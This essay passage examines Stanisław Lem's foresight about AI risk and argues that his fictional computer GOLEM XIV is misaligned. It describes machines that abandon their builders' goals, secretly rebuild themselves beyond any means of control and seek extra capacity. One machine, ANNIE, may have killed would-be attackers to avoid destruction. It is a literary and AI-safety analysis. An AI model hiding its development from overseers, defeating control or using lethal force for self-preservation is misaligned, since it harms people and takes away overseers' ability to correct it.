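Brown bases his claim about deep learning on Lem's conviction that people would evolve machine intelligence rather than design it. Besides the passage on perceptrons, he quotes Lem's view that a device working "so so" and "approximately" would model the mind better than one built on strict logic. That was a good guess, and so was his idea of the black box. Engineers train a neural network by showing it examples, measuring its errors and calculating which small change to each connection would reduce them. They make all the changes and repeat the process many times. They do not specify how the network should solve the problem and cannot easily tell afterwards how it does.

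The comparison with evolution is looser. Evolution tries random variations on many organisms and keeps those that leave more offspring. Training usually adjusts a single network in a direction that engineers calculate, toward a target they choose. Good noted in 1959 that natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people could direct an artificial version intelligently. Calculating the direction is a large part of what makes training fast enough to be useful, which resolves the criticism that Lem could not answer. In this respect, training is more like a person learning than a species evolving, and Lem's passage on perceptrons describes learning.

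Good has at least as strong a claim to this foresight. He suggested in 1959 that people might copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. By 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuits, which its instructor would train much like a child, through positive and negative reinforcement. He also thought the machine would have to be fluent in ordinary language, while Lem wanted an amplifier that would not need to put anything into words. Lem also expected artificial intelligence too soon, as he later admitted.

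### Lem's absence from a history of AI risk

In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), the AI risk researcher Luke Muehlhauser compiled a timeline of early ideas from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993. The timeline includes three novelists of Lem's time but not Lem. It lists Jack Williamson for a 1947 story about robots that protect people from harm so zealously that they lobotomize anyone who resists, Dennis Feltham Jones for a 1966 novel about an arms race between two superpowers' computers, and Thomas J. Ryan for a 1977 novel about a program that fakes its own death.

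Muehlhauser required each entry to contribute a significant new idea about AI as a possible catastrophe. He excluded works that dealt only with whether AI was possible or when it would arrive. When a reader proposed *The Terminator*, he replied that it had introduced no important new idea. Most of what Lem says about amplifiers and perceptrons would not meet this requirement either.

Two of Lem's passages might have passed it. The timeline dates the idea that people cannot predict what follows superintelligence to a 1974 article by Julius Lukasiewicz, but Lem's remark about unimaginable dangers is about ten years older. His black box that gets around a human veto also resembles the 1970 entry, in which Good warns that a machine could arrange the appointment of its own operators so that nobody switched it off. The case for the black box is weaker because Lem's worst examples of its effects,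 a duller population and a short tail on every sixth child, fall well short of extinction.

The full English text came out a year after Muehlhauser's timeline, which is enough to explain why he missed these passages. *Golem XIV*, which had long been in English, is probably absent because its computer has no interest in ruling anyone and so doesn't meet the timeline's criterion. Muehlhauser also called the list incomplete. When a reader questioned its value, he answered that such histories show how often people reach the same conclusions independently. Lem would have been a good example of this.

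Lem later came up on LessWrong, the forum where the timeline appeared. Alexey Turchin, another writer on AI risk, credited him with an even earlier forecast in the title of *AI safety in the age of neural networks and Stanislaw Lem 1959 prediction* (2016). This recognition came too late for Lem to have shaped the ideas on Muehlhauser's list.

### Lem as a cure for the fear of superintelligence

Others have recommended Lem to people they think worry too much about AI. In a 2016 talk mocking the fear of superintelligence, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said that the field needed better science fiction and that Lem and the Strugatsky brothers had already written it. He argued that they understood the limits of utopian thinking because they had lived through the war and under totalitarian rule. American and British authors rarely understood those limits, he said, with a few exceptions such as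 the film director Stanley Kubrick.

The political scientist Henry Farrell liked the talk but disputed this part of it. In *Frankenstein's Children* (2016), he listed more than a dozen writers in English who are skeptical of utopias or humble about technology, including Ursula Le Guin, J. G. Ballard, Octavia Butler and Philip K. Dick. The list is long enough to refute the claim that such writing is exceptionally rare. Lem had a low opinion of Western science fiction, but a commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that he made an exception for Dick. Another commenter found Kubrick an odd choice for someone who dismisses AI risk, since the computer in *2001* kills its crew because of conflicts its designers failed to foresee.

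Lem is an awkward choice for the same reason. *Summa* does support Cegłowski against anyone who expects machines to rebel out of malice or ambition. But Lem saw no obstacle in principle to a machine with an IQ of 10,000, and his black box harms people by carrying out its instructions while supervised by a board that could stop it.

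## Whether Golem XIV depicts a misaligned superintelligence

The black box in *Summa* harms people by carrying out its instructions. *Golem XIV* presents nearly the opposite case, a military computer that abandons the purpose its builders gave it and, as far as anyone can prove, injures nobody. A second, stranger machine in the same book may have killed four people.

### From strategists to philosophers

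In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents *Golem XIV* as a book published by an American university press in 2047. It contains a foreword by Irving Creve, a scientist who worked with the machine GOLEM; a hostile introduction by Thomas Fuller, a retired general; two of GOLEM's lectures; and an afterword by Creve's colleague Richard Popp. Nearly everything the reader learns about GOLEM therefore comes from GOLEM itself or from people who loved or resented it.

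In Creve's history, Pentagon planners of the 1980s want a single machine to manage American strategy, including its political and economic side, to guarantee the country's supremacy. Engineers at first design each generation of computers themselves. Shortly after 2000 they start breeding them as patterns of symbols in a federal computer network, using its spare capacity at night, and produce sixty-five generations in barely a decade. This comes close to Good's intelligence explosion. Bereś (2015), in *Potwór z Massachusetts* ("The Monster from Massachusetts"), traces the idea to *Summa*, although Lem leaves it out where he introduces the intelligence amplifier.

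The builders educate the later machines much as parents bring up a child, but they do not trust education to make the machines loyal. They build in fixed values, including the national interest, the principles of the US Constitution and obedience to the President. They reason that people can change their opinions but cannot abolish the sexual urge by an act of will, so a machine with obedience built in as deeply as that urge should be free to think but unable to disobey. "Ethically stabilized" in GOLEM's full name, General Operator, Long-Range, Ethically Stabilized, Multimodeling, refers to these built-in values.

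Professor Eldon Patch warns that such a machine may cross an "axiological threshold", after which it can question every value its builders gave it. He says that if the machine cannot oppose a command directly, it will find a way around the command. Officials ridicule him, and in 2019 a computer built to have perfect morals passes every test designed to corrupt it. The next year GOLEM VI commands the maneuvers of the Atlantic alliance and defeats a staff of West Point's best graduates.

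Then the machines stop cooperating. GOLEM XII measures a general's intelligence and refuses to work with him, and the Pentagon eventually dismantles it. GOLEM XIV balks the first time it has to help draw up the annual plans for nuclear attack. It tells a meeting of experts that it has no interest in Pentagon doctrine or in America's place in the world, and it does not change its mind when threatened with dismantling. HONEST ANNIE, a more powerful machine of a new design, takes its second name from "annihilator". After nine months of training, it stops answering anyone. The Army's secret model, SUPERMASTER, recommends universal disarmament to a congressional hearing, where a general tries to assault it. After spending $276 billion, the Pentagon lends GOLEM and ANNIE to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in perpetuity.

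GOLEM lectures there for six years while ANNIE stays silent. A few hours after GOLEM's forty-third lecture, both machines draw extra power for several minutes and then go dead. Most of the experts who examine them think the machines damaged themselves on purpose so that nobody could revive them. Popp does not know whether they moved on to a higher form of existence or died in the attempt.

### The fork in the first lecture

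GOLEM's first lecture gives an unflattering account of human beings. Animals act on instructions that evolution has built into them. Human ancestors lost many of these instructions and would have died out if intelligence had not made up for the loss, so GOLEM regards intelligence as an emergency repair. It also holds that evolution preserves the genetic code and uses bodies only to pass it on. By that standard, as Bereś explains the argument, algae that live on sunlight are better engineered than people, who have to eat other organisms.

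The lecture ends with a signpost from a folk tale, where a traveler will lose his head on one road and his life on the other. GOLEM thinks the human brain is already near the limit of what its material allows, so people cannot keep up with higher minds by improving it. They can accept the care of such a mind, which will give them the results of its knowledge but not the knowledge itself, which would not fit into their heads. They would be like children who "will never grow up". Or they can keep their claim to intelligence by leaving their bodies and becoming something else, in which case natural man perishes. They can also stand still, but GOLEM predicts that they would stagnate and feel like prisoners, and it expects them to give up their nature.

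In a comment on Lem.pl, Lem says that he never advocated abandoning the human being and that nobody could seriously express such a view. He also rejects GOLEM's opinion that human emotions and the ethics of the Gospels are superfluous. He accepts GOLEM's account of humanity's accidental origin, though GOLEM states it with more pathos than he does. He also accepts the thesis about genes and bodies, which he says he published three years before Richard Dawkins. He is right about the dates, since the first lecture appeared in 1973 and *The Selfish Gene* in 1976. He compares the book to a projector that enlarges his own views, and he told Bereś in an interview that he had faked GOLEM's certainty.

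These remarks are a reason not to read the lectures as Lem's program. Owczarek (2019) reads the lectures that way in *Rozum wyzwolony* ("Reason Liberated"), writing that Lem reveals his own position through GOLEM's treatment of the body as an obstacle to the mind. Lem may well have thought bodies were badly designed, but he drew no such conclusion from it.

In *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych*, which compares GOLEM's forecast with kinds of technological singularity, Palm (2023) points out that GOLEM has no grounds for treating the two roads as exclusive. A higher mind might raise its wards to its own level, and people who had rebuilt themselves might build a higher mind. GOLEM offers no argument against this. It says that its proofs would not fit into human language and that it has therefore asserted its conclusions without them.

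### Whether GOLEM is a singularity or an existential threat

Palm distinguishes three kinds of singularity. In a forecasting singularity, taken from Vinge, superior minds change the world in ways that inferior minds cannot understand and so cannot predict. In a convergent singularity, taken from the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, human and machine intelligence merge and spread until they have turned the matter of the universe into a computer. In an existential singularity, taken from Bostrom, the growth of superhuman intelligence creates an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

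Palm concludes that both of GOLEM's roads fit the forecasting kind best, because superior minds might do things that ordinary people could not understand. The fit is conditional, since those minds might also choose to act in ways that people understood. Palm finds no existential threat on either road, because people who shed their bodies would continue as the same intelligent beings in another form, and people under a higher mind's care would still benefit from its knowledge.

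Palm is less convincing about life under a guardian. Bostrom's definition does not require anyone to die, and a species that can never again understand the most important events around it has arguably lost much of its potential permanently. Palm grants that permanent care may mean keeping people at least one level below their guardian, but gives more weight to the lack of hostility in GOLEM's forecast, even though a friendly guardian could still keep people from ever governing themselves.

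Owczarek treats GOLEM as an example of the singularity, mainly in the sense of an intelligence explosion. For her, the appearance of a mind that people can neither understand nor control is enough. Palm considers what that mind does next, and presents GOLEM's story as a case where superhuman intelligence arrives without necessarily leading to a singularity. GOLEM does not threaten humanity's existence or try to fill the universe with thought, though Palm leaves open whether it changed the world in some way people could not grasp. In Popp's afterword, the public has forgotten GOLEM within a few years and nobody visits the gallery above its remains, which supports Palm's reading.

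### The case for calling it misaligned

AI risk writers have shown little interest in GOLEM's case. A web search found none who call it misaligned, although one search can easily miss forum posts and papers.

The first premise of the case is that GOLEM's builders had a definite goal. They wanted a strategist that served the national interest and obeyed the President, and they tried to make those values as permanent as an instinct. Fuller, who defends the builders, agrees that they wanted as much control over GOLEM as possible. None of the politicians, officers and companies involved was trying to build a philosopher.

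The machine also has to pursue a different goal. In its last lecture, GOLEM says that it has no tasks it cannot give up, no heritage and no feelings, and asks what it can be "but a philosopher on the attack". It wants to find out what its existence is, where it came from and where it leads. GOLEM has given up the end that the tactics were supposed to serve, which goes further than disagreeing about the tactics.

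The last premise is that the builders cannot restore the original goal. Threats fail, and Fuller complains that GOLEM changed itself so thoroughly that it could defeat every means of control. The builders could still have destroyed it, as they destroyed GOLEM XII, but they would have been left without a strategist. When they started again with ANNIE, the new machine would not even talk to them.

All three premises hold, so GOLEM is misaligned. Palm doubts whether it is a superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense, because Bostrom lists powers such as manipulating people, hacking and making money, and GOLEM cares only about knowledge. But GOLEM could have these powers without being interested in using them. Creve reports that it can model the person it is talking to and predict what that person will say much later. According to the instructions for visitors, it thinks at more than a million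 times human speed.

### Concealment, power and harm

A machine with the wrong goal may still be honest and harmless, but GOLEM was not entirely honest. Fuller accuses it of becoming its own builder without telling anyone. He quotes its reply to a congressional committee that it had informed no one, "in that fine tradition whereby Daedalus too declined to inform Minos" about feathers and wax. In the myth, Daedalus makes wings to escape from King Minos, so the joke amounts to a confession. Creve, who is on GOLEM's side, does not deny the subterfuge but says that wanting to make GOLEM a slave of the Pentagon was far worse.

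GOLEM hid how far it had developed, but this falls short of what AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment, in which a system pretends to share its builders' goals until it can safely stop pretending. When the military asked for attack plans, GOLEM refused openly, while its builders could still have taken it apart. ANNIE stays silent, which hides its aims entirely but does not misstate them.

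Neither machine tries to rule anyone. Creve writes that GOLEM has no interest in power, so humanity is in no danger of a takeover by such machines. GOLEM tells its audience that they can smash it and that it "will not even defend itself". But it did take control of itself, and it rebuilt itself so often that the scientists at MIT no longer know its structure. It also asked for a thick new dome over its building to shield it from cosmic rays, without explaining precisely how they would harm it. The specialists suspected that it wanted room to grow.

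The dome would look familiar to a writer on AI risk, because more capacity helps with almost any goal, including the disinterested pursuit of knowledge. GOLEM refrained from forcing people into some ideal order because, according to Popp, it regarded this as senseless, like using violence on a geometry problem, rather than immoral. A machine with that reason for restraint might use force if it became useful. GOLEM never faced that choice. Popp says it left Earth because it could not physically transform itself any further there.

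The evidence of harm concerns the Hussites, short for Humanity Salvation Squad, a group that plans to drive a truck full of dynamite under GOLEM's building. First the truck's brakes jam. Then the radio meant to steer it breaks down, the two people leading the operation come down with meningitis, and an exploding gas tank burns their replacements. Finally the dynamite goes off during loading and kills four people. One of the group's leaders, a physicist who has attended GOLEM's lectures, notices that the accidents are getting worse and happening farther and farther from MIT. The group turns to nuclear blackmail and builds a bomb, but the machines fall silent before the group can use it.

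Popp suspects that ANNIE stopped the plot. He argues that GOLEM would have done it too subtly for anyone to see a pattern, whereas ANNIE treated people as a man treats flies, chasing them off a few times before swatting them. ANNIE may have been able to cause the explosion, since it could release energy by thought alone. Popp admits that he has no proof. The FBI confirms the fatal explosion but not its cause, and amateurs handling dynamite can kill themselves by accident.

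Bereś writes that the machines' revolt harms nobody and that the government loses only money and a strategist. Yet he also writes that the machines crushed the Hussites, a terrorist group, with accidents arranged to look natural, and that nobody could establish which machine was responsible. These claims contradict each other unless he is not counting harm to terrorists. His account also differs from that of Popp, whose case against ANNIE depends on the machine not caring whether anyone noticed.

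If Popp is right, ANNIE used lethal force to avoid being destroyed. He believes that a government attack on the machines might have ended in catastrophe, and that GOLEM knew this. Palm reports that one of Bostrom's fears is that a superintelligence might see humanity as a threat. ANNIE fits that fear much better than GOLEM does. On Popp's reading, GOLEM's promise that the machines would not defend themselves would be false of ANNIE, the more powerful of the two.

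How dark the story looks also depends on the edition. According to Bereś, the 1973 version contained the foreword, an introduction, the instructions for visitors and only the first lecture. Its readers therefore encountered a machine that refused to plan a war and promised not to fight back. The afterword, in which the Hussites appear, was added in 1981.

### Whether intelligence made GOLEM give up its orders

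The most serious objection to treating GOLEM as a case of misalignment is that it outgrew its orders as it became more intelligent, and nothing went wrong that better engineering could have fixed. This conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a machine could be far cleverer than GOLEM and still have American supremacy as its only final goal. Most people in the book believe the opposite. One professor says that artificial reason rose above military matters as it evolved. Another tells an official inquiry that "the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave".

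The story gives this view some support. GOLEM, ANNIE and SUPERMASTER came from different manufacturers, and all of them abandoned war planning. The earlier, less intelligent machines had planned wars well.

This is still weak evidence against Bostrom, whose thesis concerns which minds are possible. The fact that a few machines dropped a military goal does not show that no machine could keep one. The machines may also have shared a flaw. GOLEM and ANNIE received the same sort of ethical education, and if all three machines came from the same breeding program, a fault in it would explain the result as well as their intelligence does. The professor's remark about slaves also suited the designers, since the government was considering prosecuting them and a court cleared them on the ground that the outcome had been inevitable.

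GOLEM says it became a philosopher because, without a body, feelings or binding duties, it had only inquiry left. But the wish to find things out is also a goal, and a mind with no goals would have no reason to inquire. Creve calls curiosity the one trait GOLEM shares with people. Perhaps years of breeding for better thinkers also produced curiosity, and it proved stronger than the values the builders added later. Lem does not say so, but it would explain GOLEM's behavior without supposing that every sufficiently intelligent mind takes up philosophy.

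Lem's machines also do not become kinder as they become more intelligent. Some of Creve's colleagues rank ANNIE above GOLEM, and ANNIE cares about people least. Popp says he does not know whether a higher intellect is always further from human morality. In the story, intelligence can free a machine from its orders without making it care about people. This last point is the part of Bostrom's view that matters most for AI risk, because it means that nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to be good.

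### Whether refusing to wage war was a failure

Bereś compares the public's anger at GOLEM to that of someone whose washing machine recites the hymns of the Rigveda instead of doing the laundry. The comparison is funny because laundry is harmless, but GOLEM's job included planning nuclear attacks, and many readers will be glad that it refused. Calling a machine misaligned does not imply that its builders' goals were good. A misaligned machine can behave better than an obedient one would have, and to that extent the failure lay in what the Pentagon wanted.

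Fuller replies that the program was meant for defense, and that builders who did not try to keep control of such a machine would have been irresponsible madmen. He is an interested party, and the planners' talk of lasting supremacy makes his first claim hard to believe. His second claim is stronger, because the builders did not choose GOLEM's indifference to war and could not make sure that the next machine, ANNIE, would share its restraint.
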